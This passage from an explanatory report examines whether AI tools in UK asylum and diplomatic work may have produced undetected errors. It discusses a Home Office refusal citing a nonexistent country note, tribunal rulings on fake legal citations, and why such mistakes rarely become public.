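None of the rulings cited here decides whether the two tools are lawful. The closest case concerns a Moroccan woman who said she had fled with her child from a violent husband. The Home Office refused her claim, relying on a July 2021 country note that supposedly showed Morocco offered women in her position enough protection. A judge found that the note did not exist, according to The Law Platform's *UK Judge Questions Home Office's Alleged AI Use After Fake Evidence Cited*.

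AI use in this case remains an allegation. A language model can invent a note with a plausible date, but a caseworker could also have copied a wrong date or reference from another letter. A log of the caseworker's queries to the search tool and the results might show whether AI introduced the error. Whatever the cause, someone at the Home Office could have found the mistake by looking up the note before sending the letter.

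Judges have confirmed AI-related errors mainly in lawyers' documents. The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) deals with two immigration cases in which lawyers cited rulings that did not exist. EIN describes the decision as a stern warning to check citations and supervise staff. The Home Office played no part in those errors. The decision does show one advantage of courts, where the other side and the judge both have reason to look up a citation. A ministerial brief may have no reader who wants to prove it wrong.

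### Why cases may stay hidden

No source cited here shows that an AI error changed a diplomatic decision. The Moroccan case comes closest among asylum decisions, but nobody has shown that AI was involved.

The absence of publicly known cases is weak evidence that none have happened, because outsiders would learn of so few. If each case had a 5 per cent chance of becoming public, a figure used only for illustration, and ten had occurred, the chance that none had come to light would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. A refused asylum applicant at least receives a letter with reasons and can usually appeal, while a foreign government that receives a mistaken protest may never find out what it was based on. Wrong grants of asylum are also less likely to surface than wrong refusals, because the person who benefits has no reason to appeal.

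Official secrecy makes this worse, even for asylum. The ICO let the Home Office withhold information about the pilot evaluation partly because it concerned government policymaking and partly because someone had supplied it in confidence. Open Rights Group's *New report* claims that officials routinely cite national security to refuse requests about AI in the immigration system. Officials can have good reasons to protect a source or supplier, but an outsider cannot tell whether the withheld information would reveal a serious error or is routine.

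The errors are unlikely to show up in statistics either. According to EIN, the share of Afghan applicants who received a positive first decision fell from 98 per cent in the year to March 2024 to 44 per cent the following year. The search tool can have caused very little of that fall, because only 50 caseworkers had it, in a pilot that began halfway through the second year. If approval rates can move that far for other reasons, a few hundred wrong decisions caused by faulty summaries would not stand out.

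The public learned the details of the Curveball case because investigators could read secret reports and question the people who had handled them. Someone investigating an AI error would also need the tool's logs. Foreign ministries usually release cables only after decades. If they have deleted the logs by then, the cables alone will not show which sentences a model wrote.
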